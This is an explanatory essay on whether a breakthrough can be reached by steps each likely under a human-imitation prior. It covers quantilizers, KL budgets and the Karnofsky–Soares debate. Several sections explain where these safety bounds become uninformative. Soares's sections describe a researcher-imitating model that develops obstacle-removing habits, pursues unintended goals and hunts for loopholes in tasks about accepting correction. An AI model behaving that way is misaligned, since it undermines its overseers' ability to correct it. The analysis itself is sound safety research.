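# Breaking improbable outcomes into steps: does a breakthrough stay likely one step at a time?

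## What it means to break an improbable outcome into steps

A scientific breakthrough results from a sequence of smaller events, in which someone picks a problem, tries something, reads the result and changes course. The probability of the whole sequence is exactly the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it. This product can be tiny even when every factor is fairly large.

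Researchers in AI safety care about this because several of their proposals would keep an AI system's behaviour close to that of people, in the hope that it will then rarely do anything catastrophic. Such a system is worth building only if human-like behaviour can lead to results that people want and do not already have. Those results are improbable more or less by definition, since people would have them by now if they were likely to produce them. The value of these proposals therefore depends largely on whether a series of steps, each of which a person would be quite likely to take, can reach a result that a person would almost never produce in one go.

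### Conditional probability, the chain rule and surprisal

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the chance of A once B has happened. It equals P(A and B) / P(B), the share of the cases with B in which A happens too. Turning the formula round gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), and repeating the move for longer sequences gives the chain rule:

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

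The events need not be independent. The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a shuffled deck is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725, and the last factor is 1/49 only because three aces have already left the deck.

In an invented example, a chemist has a 1/2 chance of noticing an odd residue in a flask. If she notices it, she has a 1/10 chance of analysing it instead of washing the flask, and if she analyses it, a 1/4 chance of seeing what it is good for. The chance of all three steps happening is 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/80. At the start of the day, this is also her chance of seeing what the residue is good for, because she cannot see the use of something she has not analysed. Once she has analysed it, that chance is 1/4. Both figures are correct for the same event because they are based on different states of knowledge.

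The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, a fair coin landing heads has one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the chemist's three steps (1, 3.3 and 2 bits) add up to 6.3 bits, the surprisal of an event with probability 1/80. We can describe how surprising her discovery was in two ways. Surprise before the work is the surprisal of the whole outcome, judged from what she knew at the start, and it is 6.3 bits. Surprise at each step is the surprisal of one step, judged from everything she knew just before it, and here it never exceeds 3.3 bits.

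A one-in-a-trillion outcome has a surprisal of about 40 bits, equivalent to forty coin tosses all landing heads, twelve steps with a chance of 1/10 each, or a thousand steps with a chance of about 97% each. Anyone can therefore make the steps look likely by making them small enough. A claim that "every step was likely" means little without the size of the step, which could be one word of a text, one experiment, or a year of somebody's research.

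### Where the probabilities come from

The chemist's numbers were made up. An AI design that relies on such numbers needs a source for them, usually called a base distribution. This is the probability distribution over actions or plans that an agent starts from and that its designers keep it close to. A base distribution that gives the probability that a human would take each action is called a human-imitation prior.

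The closest example today is a language model trained only to predict text. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Because people wrote most of the training text, the trained model's probabilities approximate how likely a person is to continue a passage in a particular way. Each probability is conditional on the preceding text, as the chain rule requires, so multiplying them token by token gives the probability of a whole page or a whole research plan.

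People write up the experiment that worked and leave out most of the indecision before it, so a model of what people write is only a rough model of what they do next. Commercial assistants are an even rougher one, because companies train them again after the text-prediction stage, often by rewarding good answers, and this shifts their probabilities away from those of human text.

### Quantilizers

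An agent that imitates people will do about as well as they do. An agent that maximises a score may score much higher than people but do much worse at what the score's designer wanted. For example, a program trained on a boat-racing game collected the most points by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost over and over, without finishing the race.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent between the two, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in its base distribution by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1 it takes a random action from the top tenth. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the work, suggests using a base distribution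 of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer is a pure imitator when q = 1, and approaches a maximizer over the actions its base distribution allows as q shrinks towards zero.

Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the designers failed to write into the utility function. For a single choice, the expected cost of running a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting from the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. A quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the rest, so any surviving action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If no action has a negative cost, the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor. No other strategy that keeps within the 1/q limit for every possible cost function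 can achieve higher expected utility. Such a strategy can never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the way to maximize expected utility under that cap is to raise actions to it in order, starting with the best, as a quantilizer does.

The condition about negative costs matters because ordinary human actions could do great hidden harm and great hidden good that roughly cancel. The base distribution would then look harmless on average, but selecting from it by an imperfect score might keep the harm and lose the good. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee survives as long as there is a ceiling on how much good the unstated part of the designer's wishes can contribute. With neither a ceiling nor a floor, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

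Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the base. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three because the maximizers achieved high flawed scores but did badly at the real task. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at making a simulated robot hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game. The experiments were small, with five training runs per method, and the guarantee applied only to pinball.

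Carey's attempts at hopping show the scale of the problem. There were 3,835 recorded attempts, so the top hundredth was about 38, and a breakthrough is much rarer than one in a hundred.

### The trouble with one in a trillion

Suppose a valuable plan has a probability of one in a trillion under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most one in ten billion, which is still too low to be useful. For even a 50% chance of producing the plan, q must be two in a trillion or less. At two in a trillion, the guarantee is that the expected cost will be at most 500 billion times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of disaster is 500,000, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. In general, the bound is informative only for disasters whose probability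 under the base distribution is below q, which here means disasters about as rare as the plan itself.

This is a worst case. The real agent might be perfectly harmless, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The simplest way to build a quantilizer can also be impractically slow. It draws samples from the base distribution and discards those that score too low. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that if a sample is acceptable with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. At a thousand draws a second, a trillion draws take about 32 years. Many machines can share the work, but the total number of draws stays the same. According to a reply in a comment thread on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, it is an open problem whether a cleverer procedure could train a quantilizer directly.

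The same plan can be divided into forty steps, each with a conditional probability of about 1/2. If the agent can tell good steps from bad ones as it goes, it needs about two draws per step, or about eighty in all, and a quantilizer with q = 1/2 can take each step with expected harm at most twice that of the base distribution. But this bound covers only one choice at a time, and MIRI warned when it announced quantilizers that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games.

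### KL divergence and KL budgets

Quantilizers are one way of keeping an agent near its base distribution. A more common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action the agent might take, compare the agent's probability of taking it with the base distribution's probability, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average the results over what the agent actually does:

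KL = Σ P(a) × log₂ [P(a) / B(a)]

Here P is the agent's distribution, B is the base distribution, and the score is again in bits. The score is zero for an agent that behaves exactly like the base distribution, and infinite for one that sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under B. A quantilizer scores log₂(1/q), ties aside, because every action it can take has become 1/q times as likely. That is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 40 bits for q = one in a trillion.

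If the base distribution produces an outcome with probability p, an agent that always produces that outcome has a KL divergence from the base distribution of at least −log₂ p, which is the outcome's surprisal. For example, an agent that always makes the chemist's discovery has a KL divergence of at least 6.3 bits from the chemist.

A KL budget is a cap on this divergence, and designers can set it for each step or for a whole episode. The three steps of the chemist's discovery use 1, 3.3 and 2 bits. A budget of 4 bits per step therefore allows an agent to make the discovery every time, but a budget of 4 bits for the episode does not, because the steps total 6.3 bits.

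A KL budget is also looser than a quantilizer's cap in one respect, because KL divergence is an average. An agent that copies the base distribution 99% of the time and takes a single one-in-a-trillion action the other 1% has a KL divergence of only about 0.3 bits. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 has a larger KL divergence, 1 bit, but it can never make that action more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

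### Two questions

The chain rule holds however the improbability is spread along the path. A one-in-a-trillion result might consist of forty steps with even odds, or of thirty-nine near-certain steps and one that hardly anyone would take. In the second case, breaking the result into steps doesn't help. The first question is therefore whether each conditional probability stays high once the agent knows the earlier results, which depends on how discoveries happen and on how people (or models of people) respond to what they find.

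The amount of surprise also depends on when it is measured. Before the work starts, the result is 40 bits away from ordinary human behaviour, but if surprise is measured again after each result, the agent may never be more than a bit or two from what a person in its position would do. A limit meant to keep the agent safe has to apply to one of these quantities or the other.

One view is that a breakthrough is mostly a series of ordinary steps, each fairly likely for a capable person who has seen the results so far, so an agent kept close to human behaviour can reach it. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* explores a case like this, in which a text predictor keeps predicting a researcher's reasonable next steps beyond what anyone knows. The opposing view is that an agent that reliably reaches a one-in-a-trillion result has moved 40 bits away from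 human behaviour, however many steps the path is divided into. On this view, a safeguard too weak to cover a departure of that size in one leap is still too weak if the agent makes it gradually.

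## The case that ordinary steps can reach extraordinary results

### A researcher's next reasonable step

In late 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, read drafts of Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him that he had missed a key difficulty. After a long argument on Slack, Karnofsky published a summary in 2023, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares thought that training an AI to do research that really moves a field forward would very probably make it dangerous. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. To find out where they disagreed, he proposed an imaginary training method that was meant to be simple and on the safe side, not realistic.

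In Karnofsky's scenario, developers start with a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text. He assumes that the model at some point gains the raw ability to stand in for the best alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. The developers then use a little reinforcement learning (training by reward), perhaps ten episodes, to get the model to act exactly as one researcher, "Alice", would. Given the state of Alice's project, the model predicts a reasonable next step, then the one after that, and continues when her steps reach questions that nobody has answered.

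Suppose Alice is working out what the individual neurons in an AI system do. After decoding many of them, she has to think about how to redesign her process before doing more. Once she has decoded them all, she has to start thinking about how they fit together. Nobody has yet decoded them all, so no training text describes that situation, but a colleague who knew Alice well could still make a decent guess at what she would do. Karnofsky did not put the idea in terms of probability. In those terms, the hope is that each step stays likely given the steps before it, even when the final result would have seemed very unlikely before the work began.

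Karnofsky's argument for safety starts from what he and Soares agreed makes an AI dangerous. A dangerous AI is powerful, pursues subgoals that help with almost any aim (gaining resources, keeping options open, avoiding being switched off), and does not reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Alice pursues some of those subgoals, as everyone does, but does nothing atrocious. A fully faithful imitation of her should therefore be safe, and Soares accepted this too. Karnofsky also thought the training itself would do little harm, because it never rewards the model for ambitious results and gives the overseers few chances to reward behaviour that merely looks safe to them.

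Soares and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a model could be useful and still resemble Alice in this respect. Soares was about 85% confident that it could not, because he expected real research to require habits of mind that would lead the model away from her restraint. Karnofsky, going by his own sense of creative work, could imagine a system that was dumb in many ways and rarely reflected on its goals doing alignment research of almost any quality. He also thought that a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model to avoid egregious acts, which is a much less demanding goal than teaching it everything people value.

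He named evidence that should change each of their minds. Soares should revise his view if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of the time became the main contributors to serious alignment papers while still seeming silly in many ways. Karnofsky would revise his if AI systems were fairly often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

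In early 2023 several researchers argued that a model trained only to predict should remain a predictor rather than become an agent, however far developers scale it up. One of them concludes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this has held through substantial scaling, and now puts the risk from pure prediction at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. This is reassuring about the first stage of Karnofsky's method, but less so about the second, which adds reinforcement learning.

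### Why testing each step shortens the search

Karnofsky assumes that the model can do the research, so his hypothetical gives no reason to think a run of predictable steps leads to anything new. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a reason in an older argument about search. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he illustrated it with a safe whose lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will go through about half, or 5 × 10¹⁹, before the door opens. But if the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, which takes about fifty tries per dial and about 500 in all.

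Guessing the right combination at random has a surprisal of 66.4 bits, or 6.64 bits per dial, with or without the clicks. With the clicks, though, the burglar knows when he has one dial right before he has the other nine. Simon called this kind of partial result "recognizable progress", and he thought that people depend on it whenever they solve a hard problem. Someone looking for a proof, for example, transforms one expression into another, checks whether the new one looks closer to the theorem, and abandons that approach if it doesn't.

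The arithmetic is the same for any sequence in which a step of probability p takes 1/p tries on average. If an agent can test only the finished sequence, the costs of the steps multiply:

1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ

If it can test each step and keep the good ones, the costs add:

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

(The burglar does about twice as well because he never repeats a setting.) The table shows what happens when a 40-bit outcome, roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance, splits into equal steps that the agent can test.

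| Number of steps | Chance of each step | Average tries in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 1 in 1.05 million | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1 in 16 | 160 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 | 80 |
| 40 | 1 in 2 | 80 |

A single checkpoint halfway cuts the work by a factor of about half a million. The argument therefore works even if the steps are not tiny or nearly certain, and ten steps with a 1 in 16 chance each already take little work.

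An agent that can recognise progress at each step needs far fewer tries to complete a long sequence. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, each with a 0.9 chance of going right. The chance that all of them go right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is 152 bits of improbability. An agent that can judge only the finished product would need about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts at the whole sequence. An agent that can tell whether each step went right, and retry it if not, needs 1/0.9 tries per step, or about 1,111 in total, of which about 111 fail.

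Simon applied the same reasoning to evolution. In 1955 H. Jacobson had estimated how long life would take to arise, assuming that the waiting time is inversely proportional to the probability of the final state. The time then grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify that state, and Jacobson's estimates were so long that evolution looked improbable. Simon replied that evolution can build on stable intermediate forms, and that a similar calculation allowing for them gives much shorter times. He also pointed out that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one did, yet bacteria do it every generation, so the number of bits alone cannot determine how long something takes.

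A searcher must also be able to keep what it has found. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts him, Tempus loses the whole unfinished watch. Hora builds in stable units of ten, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000 times.

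### Conceptual jump size

How likely a step is depends on what the person or machine taking it already knows. Ray Solomonoff, who in the early 1960s helped to found the theory that measures information by the length of computer programs, wanted to build a machine that would learn from easy problems how to solve harder ones. He needed a measure of how hard a problem was for the machine at a given point in its education. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, defines the conceptual jump size of a problem as

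T / P

where T is the time it takes to test the solution and P is the probability that the machine gives that solution, using the concepts it has so far. He treats the result as an upper bound on the time the machine will need, since it may come across a better solution than the one its trainer had in mind.

Solomonoff explains the reasoning behind the ratio in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, much of which he first presented at a workshop in 1984. A gambler choosing among bets with the same prize but different prices should start with the one that offers the highest chance of winning per dollar. Likewise, a machine searching for a solution should test candidates in order of probability per second of testing. Because the test times aren't known beforehand, the machine gives each candidate a time limit in proportion to its probability, and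 doubles all the limits if nothing works. Solomonoff calculates that this method finds the solution in less than 2T/P, where T is the time needed to test the solution and P is its probability.

One of Solomonoff's examples shows how much prior learning can shorten a search. If a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the search takes 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine has noticed patterns in its earlier solutions that let it describe the new one in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds. Solomonoff guessed that existing compression methods could shorten descriptions by a factor of two or three, based on how well they compressed program files, but he had not measured any searches.

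To keep each jump small, he proposed giving the machine a training sequence, a series of problems in which the solutions to early ones become building blocks for later ones. In a programming language with ten symbols, all equally likely at every position, a particular twelve-symbol program has a probability of 10⁻¹². At a millionth of a second per test, its jump size is a million seconds, or nearly twelve days. Suppose the trainer first sets three easier problems, each solved by a different four-symbol piece of that program, and the machine adds each solution to its language as a new symbol. Each of these jumps takes about one or two hundredths of a second. The full program is then three symbols long in a language of thirteen, with a probability of 1 in 2,197, and the machine solves all four problems in about a twentieth of a second.

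The trainer in this example had to know the final program to choose the three easier problems. Solomonoff's own recipe also starts from a known solution to a hard problem. The trainer breaks the solution into simpler functions, breaks those down in turn, and then presents the resulting problems in reverse order. With a breakthrough, by definition, no trainer already knows the answer. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff reports Alex Solomonoff's ideas about how a machine could learn something that no one knows. He suggests running short searches on every available piece of data and using whatever regularities turn up as the training sequence, but he expects this to be very slow.

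Human research has an advantage over a machine starting from scratch because earlier researchers left behind many concepts and half-solved problems. A model trained on their writing would start with these too. Faster hardware also helps because it shortens T, which makes larger jumps feasible. *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, on Solomonoff's website, makes this point about his own training problems.

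### Discovery as ordinary thinking

Simon spent much of his career arguing that great discoveries do not come from a rare faculty that most people lack. If they did, a model of ordinary human behaviour might never take the decisive step. In his 1962 paper he wrote that all human problem solving, however insightful, mixes trial and error with selectivity. The selectivity comes from feedback on the paths a person has tried and from experience of similar problems. A human-imitation prior could supply much of the experience, and tests of each step would supply the feedback.

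His evidence in 1962 came from tasks such as proving theorems, solving puzzles and playing chess, in which the rules are clear and anyone can recognise success. Scientific problems are often much vaguer. Simon (1973) answered that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and he saw no reason to think AI would need new kinds of problem-solving process for ill-structured problems. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he concluded that if scientists are problem solvers, nobody needs a separate theory of scientific discovery.

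The psychologist Robert Weisberg came to a similar view through case studies of scientists, inventors and artists. He argues that creative people remember, compare, reason by analogy and revise much as everyone else does, and that their results are extraordinary because of what they know and how far they develop their work.

This thesis is about the kind of thinking involved, and ordinary thinking can still produce a very improbable thought. Guessing a stranger's ten-digit telephone number takes only ordinary thinking, but the chance of a correct guess is one in ten billion. Even if Simon and Weisberg are right that discovery requires no special faculty, a particular discovery could still depend on a step hardly anyone would take.

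### Recognisable progress and the least likely step

The short searches in the examples above depend on the agent telling good steps from bad ones almost without error. If each step it tries again has a 0.9 chance of being good, and its check is right 99% of the time for good and bad steps alike, about one in 890 of the steps it accepts will be bad. The chance that all 1,000 accepted steps are good is then about 33%. If the check is right only 90% of the time, that chance falls to about one in 200,000. The real odds may be better, because researchers can often go back and repair a mistake once they notice it.

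In mathematics, a proof checker can be nearly as reliable as a click. Alignment research, Karnofsky's own example, has no comparable check. Soares told him that people had often placed hope in alignment work that Soares considered obviously hopeless, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the two of them might look at the same AI-written papers and each conclude that he had been right. A model that imitates Alice also imitates her judgement of what counts as progress, so if she can't recognise progress, a faithful copy of her can't either.

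The total number of tries also depends heavily on the least likely step. Ten steps at even odds and one step with a chance of about one in a billion come to 40 bits, the same as forty steps at even odds. The ten easy steps take about twenty tries in total, but the hard one takes about a billion, however well the agent can recognise success. Such a step is a problem only if it can't be divided further, and Solomonoff wrote that training sequences would contain conceptual leaps that nobody knew how to break into smaller jumps. When hints and simpler problems failed, his remedy was "Brain Surgery", in which a programmer writes the missing function directly into the machine, which requires the programmer to know the function already.

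## The case that the improbability of the whole does not go away

Solomonoff's machine needed help from someone who already knew the answer to get past a leap that couldn't be broken into smaller steps. If hard research contains leaps like that, a model of ordinary human behaviour will get stuck at the first one, even if it handles the other steps well. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Soares gives a reason to expect such leaps. A separate argument is that an agent that reliably produces one-in-a-trillion results behaves very differently from people, even if no single step was hard.

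### What Soares thinks research requires

According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares thinks developers could train a shallow imitator to do routine work, such as analysing a thousand neurons in much the way that a team at the AI company Anthropic had analysed ten. The harder step is deciding what to do with the resulting observations, on which the plan gives little guidance. Soares thinks the most useful examples to imitate at that step are of people working out how the problem fits into a larger aim, gaining general knowledge that might help later, or finding and removing obstacles. Those habits serve almost any goal, including goals the developers never intended.

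Soares is particularly worried about reflection. To do some kinds of research well, a person has to keep asking what she is trying to do and why, and the answer may change what she wants. It is hard to bring a research agenda into line with one's larger goals without also revising those goals. Soares has in mind an AI that forms new concepts and starts thinking in new ways, as people often do when they work on a hard problem, rather than one that rewrites its own code.

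He expects a model trained to predict Alice, the researcher in Karnofsky's hypothetical, to either pick up these habits or amble. It may pick them up because Alice relies on them when she is stuck. If it does, it will keep reflecting and removing obstacles after training ends, possibly in pursuit of strange goals, and its developers can't simply switch the habits off because the model needs them to make progress. If it doesn't, it might decode the first neuron again, start on an unrelated network, or write at length about what it has already done, when Alice would start to think about how the decoded neurons fit together.

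Ambling is a problem for the first view even if the model never becomes dangerous. Each of those moves resembles something Alice might do, so a model could rate every step as fairly likely and still make no progress. The first view holds only if the particular steps that lead to the result are likely.

Soares also thinks that a model will learn Alice's restraint much more slowly than her resourcefulness. Human writing is full of people gathering knowledge and getting round obstacles, but a model can predict most of Alice's decent behaviour without learning that she is decent. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve her goal. A model with the wrong idea of her goals would therefore make few errors for training to correct.

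Soares said that his 85% confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player describes how a trained AI might go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He admitted that the players have to make everything up and can rarely agree on whose claims are less plausible. Karnofsky thought that someone who had worked through the question in much more detail than he had might reach 70%. Soares also pointed out that most people never invent enough to make a noticeable difference, and that societies capable of so much new reasoning usually go through large cultural changes. These observations are real evidence that the whole result is rare, which both sides accept, but they don't show how the rarity is divided among the steps.

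Karnofsky also said how good the AI-led alignment papers would have to be before Soares should change his mind. They would have to reach about the 20th percentile of a list of papers that Karnofsky admired, and push past the research frontier without seeming to come from a weird trick. This test, like the one he set for himself, concerns whether good research needs dramatic reflection. He could not think of a similar test for whether an AI's restraint would last.

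### Backing up from a failed approach

A researcher who commented on the post gave an example of the kind of step Soares seems to have in mind. The commenter had spent several weeks trying to show that a certain probability distribution must take a specific form, then became convinced that it doesn't. A researcher in that position has to ask what the result was meant to achieve and how else to achieve that. The same questions can come up within minutes, when a promising idea turns out to be a dead end, or after years, when a whole approach fails. They come up only when nobody has a correct plan from the start, as is normal with an open problem.

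Asking the question is an ordinary step for a researcher. The commenter does it at every scale of work and guessed that engineers do too. Finding a good answer may be much less ordinary, and the commenter disagreed with Soares about what slows researchers down. As the commenter understood him, Soares thinks the slow part is noticing that one's picture of the problem is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thought the slow part, at least for competent researchers, was finding useful and correct pieces of a new picture among exponentially many possibilities.

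If the commenter is right, the first view's arithmetic might still work, because a researcher who can confirm the pieces one at a time can also search for them one at a time. But she has to find them all at once if they make sense only together.

The commenter gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did, but could see how the habit might become dangerous. Suppose developers ask an AI to work out how to build systems that accept correction, and it concludes that the task is impossible as stated. An AI that always tries to identify the purpose of a request and other ways to achieve it will tend to look for loopholes.

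### Optimization measured in bits

Soares's argument concerns what happens at particular steps. The argument from the whole result needs a way to say how far an agent has moved from ordinary behaviour, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed one in 2008. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and assigns each one the probability it would have if nobody were steering. The agent's optimization power is then

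−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that lands in the best trillionth of outcomes scores about 40 bits.

This differs from the surprisal of the exact outcome, which is 40 bits for every sequence of forty coin tosses. For someone who wants as many heads as possible, getting twenty counts as only 0.8 bits, because more than half of all sequences contain at least twenty heads. Getting forty heads counts as the full 40 bits. Any page that Alice writes is an improbable string of words, but a breakthrough is improbable in a stronger sense, because results that good or better are rare even when taken all together. Pointing out that every long sequence of events looks improbable in hindsight therefore does not refute the second view.

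The probabilities can come from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁴⁰ always picks from the best 2⁻⁴⁰ of its base distribution, so if the ranking is right, its choice scores at least 40 bits. A pure imitator of the people behind that distribution averages about 1.4 bits, by luck alone.

Yudkowsky noted that the score depends on the starting point. A solution that seems obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, and the person gives it little credit because it comes to her with no apparent effort. Likewise, a researcher who has seen all the earlier results may find the next step obvious. This lowers the score for that step but doesn't change the score for the whole, judged from the start.

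One reader objected that the measure does not account for the number of trials, or for how many have to happen one after another. For example, the burglar who opens Simon's safe has hit a 66-bit target whether he needed 500 tries or 5 × 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky told another reader that effort was a different quantity, and that he was not trying to describe how hard the outcomes were for any particular kind of search.

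A high score therefore doesn't show that a result is hard to reach. This is compatible with the second view, which is about safety. If an agent is supposed to be safe because it behaves like people, the argument for its safety weakens as its behaviour becomes less like theirs. Adam Jermyn reasoned similarly about quantilizers in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). He concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful than the model it draws from, and that it also takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings.

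### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a short message

A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its strategy in n bits, even though a quantilizer sounds much milder than a maximizer. One of them may need c extra bits to match the other, but c stays the same however large n is.

The first half shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. If the base distribution consists of random programs, it produces the optimizer's strategy, the best that fits into n bits, with probability at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ keeps only the best actions, up to that share of the probability. Everything it keeps is at least as good as the optimizer's strategy, because that strategy alone would fill the share.

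The second half shows that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A fixed pseudo-random generator can draw a long list of strategies from the base distribution, and anyone can reproduce the same list. About one entry in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ. The first of these almost certainly appears among the first 16 × 2ⁿ entries (the chance that it doesn't is about one in nine million), so n + 4 bits are enough to give its position. The optimizer can send that number with a short standard instruction to generate the list and carry out the strategy at that position. That strategy is a random pick from the top 2⁻ⁿ, which is what a quantilizer chooses, and the optimizer is free to send something better.

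Both halves assume an encoding rich enough that the agent can specify a strategy by giving a program that produces it, or a world where it can get the same effect by typing the program into a computer. The first half also assumes that the base distribution produces any given n-bit strategy about once in 2ⁿ draws. That is reasonable for random programs, but people do not type random programs. A human-imitation prior may give a short and devastating strategy almost no probability, and a quantilizer built on it would then be both weaker and safer than the optimizer. The second half still holds with a human-imitation prior, provided that the optimizer can refer to the model of human behaviour without spelling it out.

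Suppose people steering a robot by joystick make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4, built on a model of their steering, will do better than they do. It is in effect a human imitator with an attached optimizer that can contribute at most 2 bits. With q at one in a trillion, the optimizer can contribute about 40 bits, the length of five typed characters, which is enough to choose among roughly a trillion things a person might have done.

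Limiting what an AI can output is an old idea for containing one, and researchers at MIRI had generally found it unsatisfactory. Anyone who shares their doubts has reason to doubt a quantilizer with a very small q. But the comparison does not make the quantilizer worse than its own guarantee implies. An agent that takes the best of N random human drafts can make any action at most N times as likely as before, because the action must first appear among the drafts. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap, and when N is a trillion, the cap is equally uninformative for both.

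### Averages and rare steps

Researchers usually judge a predictive model by its average surprisal per step. A path can have a low average and still contain a step that an agent has almost no chance of taking. Suppose that 999 of a path's 1,000 steps each have a probability of 0.99, and the remaining one has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The easy steps contribute 0.0145 bits each, or 14.5 bits together, and the hard one contributes 40 bits. The average is 54.5 / 1,000, or about 0.05 bits, the same as for a path whose steps are each about 96% likely. The table compares these two paths for an agent that can test and retry each step.

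| Path of 1,000 steps | Total surprisal | Average per step | Average tries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at about 0.963 | 54.5 bits | 0.05 bits | about 1,040 |
| 999 steps at 0.99, one at 2⁻⁴⁰ | 54.5 bits | 0.05 bits | about 1.1 trillion |

The second path takes about a billion times as many tries, which you can tell from the probability of the least likely step but not from the total or the average.

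Even that figure can mislead if the steps are too small. Suppose the decisive idea is eight words long, and each word has a 1/32 chance given the words before it. Each word has a surprisal of only 5 bits, so no single word looks very unlikely, but the whole idea has a surprisal of 40 bits. An agent that could tell after each word whether it was on the right track would need about 256 tries. In practice, nobody can test the first three words of an idea, so the agent has to produce all eight before it learns whether they are right, and it would need about a trillion tries. A step therefore has to be large enough for somebody to judge the result.

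### Thoughts that never reach the page

Written steps may also differ from the steps that a person took. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that words are only a trace of people's thoughts, and that most of their thinking never appears in a form that anyone could put into a dataset. He concluded that imitating human text alone would probably never produce a powerful system, unless the system became capable enough to work out how the people who wrote the text think. At that point, in his view, it would no longer be thinking the way they do.

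A researcher might write in a notebook that an experiment failed and, on the next line, propose a new one. Between those two lines, the researcher may have had a dozen ideas and dropped eleven. A model trained only on notebooks may get from the first line to the second in a way that no person would. If so, written steps that look human would be weak evidence that the process behind them is human.

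The claim is weaker as an argument about probability. If the new experiment is a surprising thing to write after the failed one, a good model of the text gives it a low probability, whatever the researcher was thinking. Leaving thoughts out of the text can even make a step look less likely than it was, since a proposal that surprises the reader may have been obvious to someone who had just ruled out eleven others.

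Another commenter on Karnofsky's post had a similar worry about models that are given only occasional surface traces of a much richer process, and so mostly rejected the idea that text prediction could produce a first-rate researcher. If it could, the commenter leaned towards Karnofsky's side and thought such a model might well strongly prefer to fit in and follow norms.

### Whether breakthroughs contain a rare step

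An agent kept close to human behaviour will almost never get past a 40-bit step that it cannot break into smaller ones, but this doesn't show that breakthroughs contain such steps. A result that scores 40 bits may have come from forty steps that each had an even chance, and the thousand-step path with one impossible step is hypothetical. Soares gives a reason to expect trouble at particular points, but his confidence rests mostly on imagined training runs, and he never put a probability on any step.

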